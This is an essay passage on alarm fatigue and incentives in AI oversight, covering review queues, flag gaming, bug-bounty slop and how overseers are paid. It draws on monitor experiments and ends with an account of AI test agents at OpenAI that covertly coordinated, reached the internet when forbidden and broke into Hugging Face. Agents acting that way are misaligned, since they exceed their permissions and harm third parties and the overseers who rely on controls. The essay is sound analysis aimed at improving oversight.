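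Hospitals provide evidence from real work. Devices in adult intensive care units produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% require no clinical action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, researchers at a children's hospital filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the patient's room, and compared this with how many alarms from the same patient had needed no action in the previous two hours. Their model gave these response times:

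| Recent alarms that needed no action | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The nurses had good reason to be skeptical, since only 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on the ward required action. But the study was too small to adjust for other differences between nurses or patients. Nurses whose patients set off the most alarms may just have been busier.

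Children's Hospital of Philadelphia describes a larger study that used 551 hours of video and accounted for several such factors. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Their response times also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would double them in about five hours. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to pointless alarms may matter more than exposure in the last few hours. If so, one quiet afternoon won't help a tired investigator much.

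In interviews reported in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an intensive care nurse said she would silence an alarm without checking if the same one kept sounding for a patient who had been there for several days. Another described a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because the alarm had been silenced.

Security teams face a problem closer to that of AI investigators, but few experiments have involved their analysts. For example, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) used only simulations to test its method for showing analysts how much to trust an alert, and left a 40-person trial for future work.

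### Tornado warnings

Like overseers who raise flags, forecasters who issue tornado warnings rely on judgment and incomplete evidence. About 70–75% of warnings in the United States are false alarms, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the public less likely to take shelter.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter analyzed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. Casualties are an indirect measure of alarm fatigue, though, because they don't show who heard a warning and ignored it.

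*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 804 households by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events, asking people what they had done. Where a county's share of false alarms was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a respondent had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet respondents had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the areas had rates above 50%.

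In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States about tornado warnings. Neither a county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice more false alarms.

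Trainor and colleagues have somewhat better evidence on behavior because they asked about a specific, recent event, but only 11% of the households they sampled responded. None of these studies could assign false alarms to counties at random, and counties with many false alarms differ in other ways. The effect is probably real in some settings, but its size is very uncertain.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a controlled experiment in which people decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a recommendation that was sometimes a false alarm. The experiment had 354 participants and found a moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference, but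 adding a probability to the forecast improved both people's decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. This suggests putting probabilities on flags too, since an investigator who reads "10%" has less reason to feel misled when the flag proves wrong.

People may also forgive a false alarm that they consider justified. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents defined it as a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, while 35% defined it as a warning issued without good cause. This resembles the difference between a sound flag and a careless one. But respondents' definitions did not predict whether they took protective action.

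A single false alarm may not do much damage either. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) surveyed people who had received an earthquake alert on their phones. Of those who felt no shaking, 398 said they would trust the alerts less and 1,022 said it made no difference.

### Machine alerts and human flags

The queue calculation applies equally to both kinds of flag, because a check takes the same 15 minutes whoever asked for it. The response rates in the experiments carry over less well, because Bliss and colleagues' alarms came without reasons and students could only guess which to answer. An overseer's flag quotes evidence, so an investigator with too little time can at least pick those with the strongest evidence.

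Human overseers also raise far fewer flags than software does, but flags from both often end up in the same queue. Suppose software raises 190 of the 200 daily flags and 5% of those are right, while people raise the other 10 and 30% of those are right. An investigator who sees a single list will find that about 6% of the flags are right, and may assume a colleague's careful report is just as unlikely to be right. Separate queues, or a label showing the source, would let her learn how often each source is right.

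Labeling each flag with the overseer's name is risky. Even a careful overseer may, through bad luck, go a whole quarter without a confirmed finding. If investigators learn to skip that person's flags, the overseer gets a bad reputation that is hard to repair, because skipped flags can't be confirmed. Whoever triages flags should therefore see the evidence but not the name.

Alarm fatigue in investigators can also reduce reporting, because human overseers notice when investigators ignore them and may stop raising flags if they never get a response. Studies of machine alarms cannot measure this effect, since a hospital monitor keeps sounding its alarm however often nurses silence it.

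### Reducing false alarms from AI monitors

When software raises most of the flags, the best place to reduce false alarms is the software itself. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that how evidence is presented to an AI overseer can greatly change how many false alarms it raises. They had five AI models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the customer reviews shown to the models always included evidence of the violation. The study used 19 tasks and analyzed 4,551 judgments.

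Chen and colleagues varied the *trace*, an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. Some recommendations had no trace, while others had a detailed walk through every requirement. Across the five models, the share of correct recommendations that the overseers rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. The overseers caught nearly all bad recommendations either way. A detailed trace gave them more claims to verify, and they sometimes treated a claim they couldn't confirm as an error.

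The reviews in these tests did not identify the restaurants they described. In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not link a review to a restaurant. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this complaint. With the most elaborate trace, which also included a claim that a particular requirement had been double-checked, adding the names lowered the false alarm rate by about 32 percentage points for Qwen3-Next-80B, 28 for Gemma 3 27B and 21 for MiniMax M2.5.

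Even with the names, detailed traces still caused false alarms in Qwen, whose false-alarm rate rose from 25% with no trace to 65% with the most elaborate one. The traces barely affected the other two models in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Stronger monitors may have less of this problem, but two models from one company are weak evidence for that.

Filtering out low-confidence flags would not have helped with the worst overseer, Qwen. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

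Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed trace is worth its extra false alarms only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. But half of their cases were bad. If the same error rates held in 10,000 cases, 2% of them bad, the detailed trace would prevent about 3 misses and add about 2,060 false alarms, so a miss would have to be roughly 700 times as bad as a false alarm for the trace to be worth using.

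Monitors of AI agents can easily be missing the same links. If a monitor sees a list of denied requests without knowing which agent made each one, it may well flag agents that did nothing wrong. An employer can add the agent, step and file to every line of the log. Removing the agent's account of its own work is riskier, because the misbehavior may be a false claim in that account. Chen and colleagues suggest having one model verify the trace while another judges the output, so that the trace doesn't change the second model's threshold. Their study doesn't show how well this would work when the evidence of misbehavior is hidden.

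Adjusting a monitor to each project can also help, for example by letting it ignore long sessions in projects with slow tests. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reports that training that included setting alarms for individual patients reduced both false alarms and fatigue. But exceptions can stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that in rule sets for detecting cyberattacks, exclusions added to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist. An employer should give every exception an owner and an expiry date, because a forgotten exception may eventually hide something harmful that an agent does.

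### Managing the queue

With severity tiers, reviewers see the most serious flags first. If 20 of the 200 daily flags go into a top tier, reviewers can check them all in five hours. Their remaining 25 hours cover 100 of the other 180 flags, so the lower tier's backlog still grows by 80 a day. After 20 working days, a new flag in that tier would wait 16 working days, longer than it would have without tiers. A severe case put in the lower tier by mistake would wait just as long.

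The US National Weather Service uses such a tier for its worst tornadoes. *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues, 2025) examined all 89 "tornado emergencies" issued under the tiered system from 2014 to 2023. Only 3% were false alarms, compared with 69% of all tornado warnings, partly because forecasters are supposed to confirm that a tornado exists before declaring an emergency. But the emergencies covered only 23% of tornadoes rated EF-3 or higher, the intense ones that cause most deaths. A top tier can stay credible by being selective, but reviewers then still need to take the tier below seriously.

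Urgency tiers seem to influence how people respond. In an experiment with spoken alarms, *Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) found that the cry-wolf effect was weaker for alarms people perceived as urgent. This advantage would probably disappear if overseers marked every flag urgent.

A quick first check saves the most time. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each of the 200 flags, that takes 6 hours and 40 minutes and leaves time for 93 full checks. The backlog stops growing if reviewers can close the other 107 at the first check. They will sometimes close a real case. If they wrongly close 5% of severe ones, the company misses one every ten working days, compared with the four a week it misses by rushing every check. Fully checking a few randomly chosen closed flags each day would show whether the 5% is realistic.

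Some alarms stop before anyone needs to act. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 94% of blood-oxygen alarms were in the lower of two priority levels, and two-thirds of those stopped without anyone silencing them, although staff may have helped some of the babies in the meantime. Holding minor flags for an hour could similarly remove cases where an agent corrects its own false report, but it would be a bad idea for anything that does damage quickly.

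Merging duplicates helps when many flags concern the same event. In the example, reviewers could keep up if merging reduced the 200 flags to 120. But similar flags may have different causes. An agent that encodes an icon and one that encodes a stolen key trigger nearly the same alert, and merging them could hide the stolen key. Software should therefore group flags only when they share a session or a known cause. It should also keep a count of the flags in each group, because several overseers independently noticing the same thing is stronger evidence than one noticing it.

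Hiring more reviewers is the most direct solution. If an hour of review costs $60, the missing 20 hours cost $1,200 a day and pay for checks on 80 more flags, about 0.8 of which are severe. That is $1,500 for each additional severe case checked, which may be cheap compared with a stolen key. Exactly 50 hours would not be enough, however, because flags arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save unused time from quiet days for busy ones. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is

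*u* / (1 − *u*) × average time per check

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that checks take up. With 15-minute checks, the wait is one hour if *u* is 80% and almost five hours if it is 95%.

Training reviewers to respond better has produced smaller gains. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. They still responded ineffectively to more than half of the alarms, for example by silencing them without looking into the cause.

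Feedback to overseers can prevent future false alarms if it includes the reasons past ones were wrong. Monitors might learn from a weekly summary that 40 refuted flags concerned uploads that engineers had approved in private messages. The employer could then have engineers record approvals in the log, where monitors can see them. These steps help overseers tell good transcripts from bad ones, whereas a notice after every false alarm may just make them more reluctant to flag. Recording the reasons takes a little of investigators' time. If they spend a minute on each of 120 verdicts a day, they have time for eight fewer checks.

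### Why caps and penalties hide the cost

An employer could also keep the queue within the reviewers' capacity by limiting how many flags each overseer may raise. If ten overseers each raise 20 flags a day, a cap of 12 would cut the total from 200 to 120 and end the backlog immediately. But if the 80 withheld flags each had an 8% chance of being right, about six real cases a day would go unreported. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a wasted check, those misses would do as much harm as about 122 wasted checks, while checking all 80 flags would have wasted about 74. The misses also leave no record, so the employer sees a shorter queue and a higher confirmation rate and may think the cap has worked.

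Capping the number of flags each overseer can raise does the most harm when overseers are most needed. Misbehavior is likely to come in clusters, for example after an update introduces the same fault in many agents. The overseer who reads those agents' transcripts could reach the cap by mid-morning, while a colleague with little to report still has flags left.

Penalizing false alarms has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a reward of $190 and a deduction of $10 gave the overseer a threshold of 5%. Raising the deduction to $50 would raise her threshold to 21%. In the bell-curve model with 10 bad transcripts in 10,000, her false alarms would fall from 24 to about 4, but she would catch only 3.3 of the bad transcripts instead of 5.4. This would save investigators about 20 wasted checks, but the two or so extra misses would be as bad as 40 wasted checks.

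Tornado forecasting records suggest that this risk is real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that after the National Weather Service put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. If each correct warning covered one tornado, then for every 100 tornadoes, forecasters issued about 68 fewer false alarms and missed 17 more tornadoes, or one extra miss for every four false alarms avoided. Other changes may have contributed, and an emergency manager told the newspaper that not all of the missed storms were cause for concern.

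There is still a good argument for flagging less when reviewers are overloaded, because each check then delays somebody else's flag as well as taking the reviewer's time. But an overseer cannot know how her 5% suspicion compares with the other 199 flags that day. The person who triages the queue can compare them all and leave the weakest unchecked. Those flags stay on record as uninvestigated, so the employer can count them and check a sample to estimate how many were real, then use the result to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

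## Preventing overseers from gaming the reward

Some of the flags in an overloaded queue may come from overseers who never suspected a problem. An employer who pays for sound flags no longer rewards luck, but in practice rewards any flag that convinces a grader. Overseers can exploit this in several ways, and those who mainly fear blame can overload the queue even when there is no reward.

| Tactic | Example |
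|---|---|
| Raising many weak flags that read well | A monitor looks for ordinary denied requests, quotes each one, names a plausible harm and puts the chance of misbehavior at 6%, just above the 5% threshold. |
| Using boilerplate or AI-written reasons | An annotator asks a chatbot to find something suspicious in each output and pastes in its answer unread. |
| Splitting one problem into several | An agent repeats a forbidden upload 12 times in one session, and the monitor files 12 flags. |
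| Choosing easy cases | A red-teamer keeps testing an old model that often lies about test results, and avoids a new one that may be hiding sabotage. |
| Flagging everything to avoid blame | After a manager criticizes a colleague for a miss, a monitor flags every session that involves customer data. |
| Trading favors with graders | Two overseers who grade each other's flags pass all of them. |

The rubric partly protects against padding, because a flag counts as sound only if the grader's own estimate is above the threshold. But few graders can reliably tell a 3% suspicion from a 6% one, and a patient overseer can find plenty of transcripts in that range.

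Overseers who game the reward by choosing easy cases are harder to notice because all their flags may be genuine. The security company Sophos reports in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that bounty results can skew toward less severe issues, which are useful but not always the risks it most wants to eliminate.

Assigning graders at random prevents most trading of favors, though on a small team a grader may recognize a colleague's writing. Overseers can also try to influence graders by announcing their confirmed findings, much as the agents in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment revealed wins and hid losses.

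An overseer might also withdraw a bad flag before anyone grades it. The security company Socket describes a reporter who avoided losing reputation on HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, by closing their own report as "Not Applicable". Overseers should be free to withdraw a flag when they find an innocent explanation, but withdrawn flags should stay on record and have the same chance of being sampled for grading as any other flag.

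### Why fear of blame produces too many reports

The economist Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled what happens when reporters face penalties only for staying silent. Banks in the United States must report transactions that look like money laundering. The government fines them for failing to report laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. The model follows one transaction through five steps:

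1. The transaction is either laundering or legitimate.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it an imperfect signal that is either high (suspicious) or low.
3. If it monitored, the bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves that the bank failed to report laundering, it fines the bank.

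A bank that sees a low signal will still file a report when

(chance of laundering despite the low signal) × (chance that the government uncovers it) × (fine) > (cost of a report)

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. If the bank reports only high signals, a reported transaction is about 74 times as likely to be laundering as an unreported one. If the fine is so high that the bank reports everything, a reported transaction has a 1% chance of being laundering, which the government already knew.

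With a low fine, the bank doesn't monitor. With a moderate fine, it monitors and reports only the high signals, and with a very high fine, it reports everything. In the last case, the government catches no more laundering than if the bank reported nothing, and society is worse off because the bank has paid for useless monitoring and paperwork.

The model also shows why cheap reports are dangerous. Suppose monitoring costs $10 per transaction, a report costs $50 and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering. Takáts's formulas then imply that any fine between about $171,000 and $4.5 million makes the bank report only high signals. If software cuts the cost of a report to $1, the fine has to exceed $112,000 to make monitoring worthwhile, but any fine above $89,000 makes a bank that monitors report everything. No fine produces useful reports. In general, a workable fine exists only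 if

cost of monitoring ≤ [(1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)] × cost of a report

where α is the share of transactions that are laundering and δ is the share of signals that are right. In this example, monitoring can cost at most about eight times as much as a report.

Takáts found that American data up to 2004 fit the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks and similar institutions filed about 20,000 more reports each year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 more each year from 2001 to 2004, but prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN, the agency that collects the reports, complained of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious. We can't tell from these national totals whether fines caused the decline, since prosecutors' priorities may have changed too. The argument also depends on the amount of laundering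 having stayed about the same, which is very hard to measure.

Later research gives a more mixed picture. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that in most countries reports increased while the quality of information fell. In the Netherlands, however, there were fewer reports and they became more informative, which Unger and van Waarden attribute partly to differences in legal institutions and culture. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, not only poor ones. This is consistent with the model, in which pressure is useful up to a point, but it shows that more pressure need not ruin the reports.

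Takáts suggests several remedies, two of which apply most directly to AI oversight. One is lower fines, which here means that an employer should not punish an overseer for a single miss if she handled the transcript reasonably. The other is a "safe harbor", a period in which banks that report well face no fines. An employer could likewise promise an overseer who does well on seeded cases a period without penalties, as long as she doesn't neglect her work.

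Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for every report, and raising it as reports become cheaper to write. This works less well for overseers, because a fee on every flag also discourages sound ones. The government in the model has to charge for all reports because it can't see the bank's reasons, whereas a grader can read an overseer's flag and the transcript. Takáts notes that the government could return the fees to the banking industry. An employer that charges overseers could usefully do the same, sharing the charges equally among them so that it doesn't profit.

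His most surprising recommendation is to lower fines as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and banks will already be more afraid of missing something. This is a good reason not to threaten overseers with penalties for missing the most serious misbehavior. It isn't a reason for them to flag less of it, since an organization may want to hear about even a 0.1% chance that an agent is copying security keys.

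### What happened to bug bounties

AI has already made plausible reports of software security flaws much easier to produce. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations. The curl project began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne in April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the program would stop on January 31, 2026.

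The problem was a flood of reports of invented flaws, often called "AI slop". In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk from October, Stenberg examined one report that cited a nonexistent function, a crash that does not happen and made-up output from a debugging tool. Maintainers had to disprove such claims many times a day. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project concluded that paying for reports had created "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

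The closure seemed to work at first. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, reported in late February that far fewer reports were arriving. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and he wasn't sure how much that had contributed. On March 1, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and the number of reports rose again. By April, reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, when the rate had already more than doubled.

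But these reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, matching or exceeding the 2024 level, before the slop arrived. More of the remaining reports also identified ordinary bugs. In a May post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), he said submissions were arriving at a rate of more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

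The maintainers were exhausted by then and accepted no vulnerability reports in July. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But it did not solve the problem, and Stenberg's weekly report of October 24 describes about ten new reports a day, with 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a fix or an announcement. Since October 26, curl has handled minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess them.

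Ending the bounty therefore didn't reduce the number of reports for long. It may have improved their quality, but AI models were also improving during those months. Google's experience suggests that money still attracts poor reports. Google had been offering between $100 and $31,337 per flaw in its open-source software, but on October 1 it suspended the bounty until 2027, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). At about the same time, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) described curl's unpaid reports as typically accurate, though every recent one had involved AI. The two programs differ in many ways besides pay, so this comparison is only suggestive.

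Other programs were overwhelmed too. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March and that most were false or poor. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewarded people for finding flaws in widely used free software, paused in March for a different reason. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* says that AI was finding flaws faster than projects could fix them.

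A report can identify a real bug but exaggerate its importance by calling it a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that curl had asked to join, reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that the proposed fix would have created the flaw it was meant to remove. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year, though curl had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

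Human reporters exaggerate as well. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Overseers are similarly tempted to exaggerate, which is another reason for graders to check the severity they state.

The effort of writing a report also used to limit how many people submitted one. Stenberg's October talk quotes the vendor Contrast Security on an AI scan of one large program, which cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them cost $128,000, so each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to review. Contrast has a commercial interest in this comparison, but even if reviews took a tenth as long, they would cost about 40 times as much as producing the findings.

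### Charging for unsound flags

An employer can make padding unprofitable by charging overseers for flags that graders find unsound. Suppose that, without this charge, a padded flag takes $1 worth of effort to write, passes grading 60% of the time and earns $5 when it passes. Its average profit is 0.6 × $5 − $1, or $2. An overseer who writes 20 of them a day makes $40 and, at 15 minutes per check, uses up five hours of investigators' time.

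With a charge of *d* for each flag that fails, the average profit falls to

0.6 × $5 − 0.4 × *d* − $1 = $2 − 0.4*d*

which is negative when *d* is more than $5. Suppose the charge is $6. A padded flag now loses 40 cents on average. A careful flag that takes $2 worth of effort and passes 90% of the time still earns 0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $6 − $2, or $1.90.

This is very different from charging for false alarms, which would penalize the overseer for what a check finds. She can't control that, though she can control whether her evidence justifies a check. Suppose the careful flag reports a 10% chance of misbehavior, and the employer pays $5 if investigators confirm it and charges $6 if they refute it. The overseer would lose 0.9 × $6 + $2 − 0.1 × $5, or $6.90, on average, so she would keep quiet.

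The charge works only if graders can tell padded flags from careful ones. If graders pass 75% of padded flags, the charge must exceed $11 to deter padding. But if they also pass only 80% of careful flags, an $11 charge means overseers lose an average of 20 cents on each careful flag, so they have no reason to write either kind. If both kinds pass equally often, no charge can help, because padded flags always take less work. AI makes the problem somewhat worse by making flags cheaper to write. If a padded flag costs 5 cents to write and passes at the original 60% rate, the charge must exceed about $7.40.

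A charge also discourages honest overseers who aren't sure that a grader will agree with them. Without a charge, the overseer in the example breaks even if her flag has a 40% chance of passing, but with a $6 charge she needs a 73% chance. That would stop many experienced monitors from flagging suspicious patterns that they recognize but struggle to explain.

The employer can reduce this harm by charging overseers only for clearly unsound flags, such as those that misquote the transcript, and paying nothing for borderline ones. If half of the padded flags that fail are borderline, the charge must rise above $10, but careful overseers will rarely pay it.

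Bram Cohen, the creator of the file-sharing system BitTorrent, proposes something similar for outsiders in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. He argues that people can now submit reports with a 1% chance of success because the program's owner bears the whole burden of checking them. With a $5,000 bounty, such a report is worth an average of $50 to the submitter. If an invalid report cost them a $100 deposit, they would lose $49 on average. But a deposit that depends on the verdict also punishes careful researchers who turn out to be wrong, so it would be a poor model for employees, whose work a grader can inspect.

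### Salaries, audits, limits and assigned cases

A salary removes the profit from padding and splitting, as long as managers don't count flags when they decide on promotions. It doesn't stop overseers from flagging everything out of fear, and someone who flags nothing earns as much as someone who reads carefully. The employer still needs some way to check the work.

Random audits are one way to deter overseers from padding their flags. Suppose an employer pays $5 for every flag without grading it, then thoroughly audits a tenth of them. If audits expose 40% of the padded flags they cover, the penalty for each exposed flag has to exceed $100 to cancel the $4 profit on a padded flag. If they expose 80%, the penalty has to exceed only $50. An auditor can catch more padding by asking the overseer to explain the transcript in person, which is difficult for someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer.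 Reading all of an overseer's flags from one session will also reveal whether she split one problem into several flags.

However, large penalties are hard on honest overseers. If auditors wrongly fault 10% of the careful flags they audit, an overseer will pay the $100 penalty about once per 100 flags. It is fairer to review more of her flags after a failed audit and penalize her only if the same problem keeps appearing.

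Bounty programs increasingly limit submissions based on the quality of a researcher's past reports. GitHub introduced a minimum track record for its public program in July (*Next chapter*, 2026). Researchers who don't meet it get up to four initial submissions. Researchers with enough serious findings can join a private program that pays $20,000 instead of $5,000 for a high-severity flaw. Node.js, which makes widely used software for running JavaScript, set a similar minimum after receiving more than 30 reports in a month (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). From February 19, researchers without a track record could no longer use the submission form and had to contact the security team through a chat service.

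These limits would silence many careful overseers if past quality were measured by confirmed findings, since four sound flags, each with a 10% chance of being confirmed, have a 66% chance of producing no confirmed findings. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub advises researchers that one well-researched, validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. That could be bad advice for an overseer with a 5% threshold, because ten independent suspicions, each with a 10% chance of being right, have a 65% chance of including at least one real case.

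An employer can limit how many flags an overseer is paid for, rather than how many she can submit, and base that limit on how sound her flags are. An overseer whose flags often fail audits might be paid for only five a week. She could still submit more, and someone would still triage them, so she would gain little by submitting weak flags to earn more, and a real warning would get through.

Scoring overseers on cases that the employer assigns is the strongest defense against several tactics at once. Overseers can't choose easy transcripts, and splitting one problem into several flags doesn't help if each transcript counts once. If some of the assigned cases are seeded ones with known answers, an overseer who flags everything will have a high false-alarm rate, and a friendly grader can't change the answers. But a reliable score takes many seeded cases, and red-teaming doesn't divide neatly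 into cases. Overseers might also ignore suspicious behavior outside their assigned transcripts, so they need paid time to report it.

### Whether to pay for flags at all

Besides encouraging padding, paying per flag fails to reward careful monitoring that finds nothing. Takáts cites work by Holmström and Milgrom (1991) to argue that a single incentive may not get banks to put the right effort into both monitoring and reporting. Overseers of AI also have to do both. Under a piece rate, a monitor who carefully reads 50 transcripts and rightly flags none of them earns nothing, while a colleague who skims them and writes up three oddities gets paid. Grading the flags better doesn't fix this, because the careful monitor has no flags to grade.

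Overseers paid only a salary, however, have little reason to do the extra work of writing up a suspicion or to risk annoying the team whose agent they flag. Reports to Curl also doubled after its bounty ended, which weakens its experience as evidence against payment. Bounties pay strangers for valid flaws, whereas an employer can log its overseers' work, grade their reasoning and dismiss those who cheat. Nobody seems to have compared these ways of paying overseers in real oversight teams.

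For employees, a salary with paid time for write-ups is still the safer default. Raises can depend mainly on how well overseers handle assigned cases and partly on audits of the flags they volunteer, but not on the number of flags. If overseers still stay silent, the employer could add a small bonus for sound flags and check whether weak flags become more common. Paying outside researchers for their time is harder because a company rarely knows how they spent it.

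## Protecting people who flag and answering their flags

A fair pay scheme achieves little if nobody acts on overseers' flags or if overseers suffer for raising them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for solutions to their test tasks. People and software at OpenAI had detected signs of trouble weeks earlier.

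### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe this sequence:

| Date | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board. |
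| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board and moving through the internal network. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. |
| July 5 | Responders found an administrator-level compromise of an internal service. | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. |
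| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed anything. | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| July 19 | Another alert led to an investigation. | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected them to the break-in the next day. |

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time.

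A Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that, according to the employees, OpenAI introduced no further safeguards afterwards. It also includes a reply from Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, who said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster. He added that the company had slowed some of its AI development.

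In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response, "with the benefit of hindsight". It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### Which decisions were unsound at the time

Hindsight bias makes anyone who knows about the break-in likely to overestimate how clearly the warnings pointed to it. Like an overseer who raises a flag, the people who received the warnings should be judged by whether their decision made sense given the evidence they had.

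The on-call staff in June had a plausible innocent explanation for suspicious activity. The evaluation measured how well agents could find and exploit security flaws, so some of that activity was normal. But the agents were supposed to work separately, and responders had already found them communicating. That was enough to show, before the events of July, that the agents had crossed a boundary.

Whether the staff should have stopped the evaluation depends on what a pause would have cost. Suppose a day's pause costs $50,000 and would prevent a break-in that does $10 million of damage. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. With stakes like these, letting the evaluation run was probably a mistake, but the staff may have had good reasons to think the agents couldn't reach anything outside.

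The clearest failure was in how OpenAI passed on flags, and it was a fault regardless of what the agents did later. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, but the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about it.

The decision to resume testing on July 7 is easier to defend. The leaders had discovered that the service was compromised, repaired the weaknesses they knew about and told the software's developer. It would be unfair to call them reckless just because agents were back on the internet a day later. But they could still have asked why agents had compromised the service, since repairing it did not change how the agents behaved.

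We only know about the two employees' emails because of the break-in, which makes them harder to judge. Other employees may have sent equally worried emails about problems that never materialized, so the break-in doesn't prove that their warning was sound. But OpenAI's own report supports it. When the two employees wrote, the company had mostly focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding rather than on research work such as these evaluations, so the gap they warned about was real.

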